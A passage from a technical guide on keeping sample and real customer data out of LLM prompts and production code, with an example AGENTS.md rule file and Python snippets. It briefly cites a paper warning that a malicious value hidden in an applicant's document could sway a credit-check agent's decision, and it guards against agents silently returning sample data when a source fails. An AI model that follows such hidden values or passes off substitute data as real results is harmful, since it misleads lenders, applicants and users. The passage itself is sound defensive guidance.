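This removes the sample date and most of the need for it. The model can still return the delivery date instead of the due date, or recall a date from training. A sensible approach is to start with the schema alone and add an example only for an error found in testing. For instance, if the model keeps confusing delivery dates with due dates, one sample invoice with both dates may help.

### Real customer records as examples

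A real invoice from the company's files is a convenient example because it has the right layout and someone has already checked the record. Some systems automatically select past records that resemble the new input as examples. But if such a record leaks, one customer's data appears in another's record or conversation.

A real record is also harder to detect than a fictional one, because a search of the company's database will find both the supplier and the invoice number. Even without a leak, the prompt template sends the customer's details to the model with every request, possibly for years. If the customer later asks the company to delete their data, staff may not think to check the prompt.

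In regulated businesses, a leaked example value can affect a legal decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system that checks the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. US law requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. The paper warns that a malicious value hidden in an applicant's document could change the decision and leave the lender mistaken about its real basis. An income figure copied from a sample applicant could have the same effect without any attacker.

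Guda and colleagues designed a system for applicants' documents in which only the necessary fields are extracted, and the personal information in them reduced, before the model sees them. The same principle applies to examples, which need even less real information because they only have to show the form. Removing the name alone is not enough, since an unusual amount and date may still identify the customer. It is safer to write a new record with the same fields and difficulties, such as a missing due date or two currencies.

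### Keeping sample data out of production code

In a repository, folders can mark example data as tags do in a prompt. Fixtures belong in the test folder. The released program should exclude that folder so that any import from it fails. A team that needs sample invoices for demonstrations can give the demo its own start command, its own database and a visible "Sample data" banner on every page.

A coding agent also needs to know these rules. Many projects keep instructions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md, which could include:

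```text
Sample data belongs only in tests/fixtures. Code in src/ must not
import it or copy values from it.
If a data source fails, raise an error. Never return sample or
generated data in its place.
If you need a key or an address that you don't have, ask for it.
```

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in such files and strongly recommends auditing them. This sensitivity makes the rules above more useful, but also makes a forgotten line such as "use sample invoices for now" more dangerous. Agents can still break a written rule, so an automatic check should reject any change to production code that imports from the test folder.

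The invoice function itself becomes shorter without the fallback:

```python
def get_unpaid_invoices():
    reply = requests.get(BILLING_URL, timeout=5)
    reply.raise_for_status()
    return reply.json()
```

The page can catch an error from the request and tell the user that the invoices are unavailable, but it should let mistakes in the code stop the program.

The same rule applies to single fields. If the field is absent, `invoice.get("due_date", "2025-01-31")` returns the sample date, while `invoice["due_date"]` raises an error. A field that is present but null means that nobody found a due date, so the page should show "not stated".

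Tools that agents use should also report failure clearly. OpenAI's sample setup for a GPT-4.1 coding agent includes a tool that prints "Done!" whether or not it has changed the file, so OpenAI has to instruct the model in the prompt to look for warnings above that line. The model wouldn't need this instruction if the tool returned an error. For programs that combine several tool calls, OpenAI suggests telling the model to return "a clear structured failure" if a required result is still missing.

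OpenAI advises developers to keep prompts in application code and to test every change against representative fixtures. The test invoices need to differ from the examples in the prompt. If the Acme invoice were both a prompt example and a test case, a model could get a perfect score on it by copying the example.
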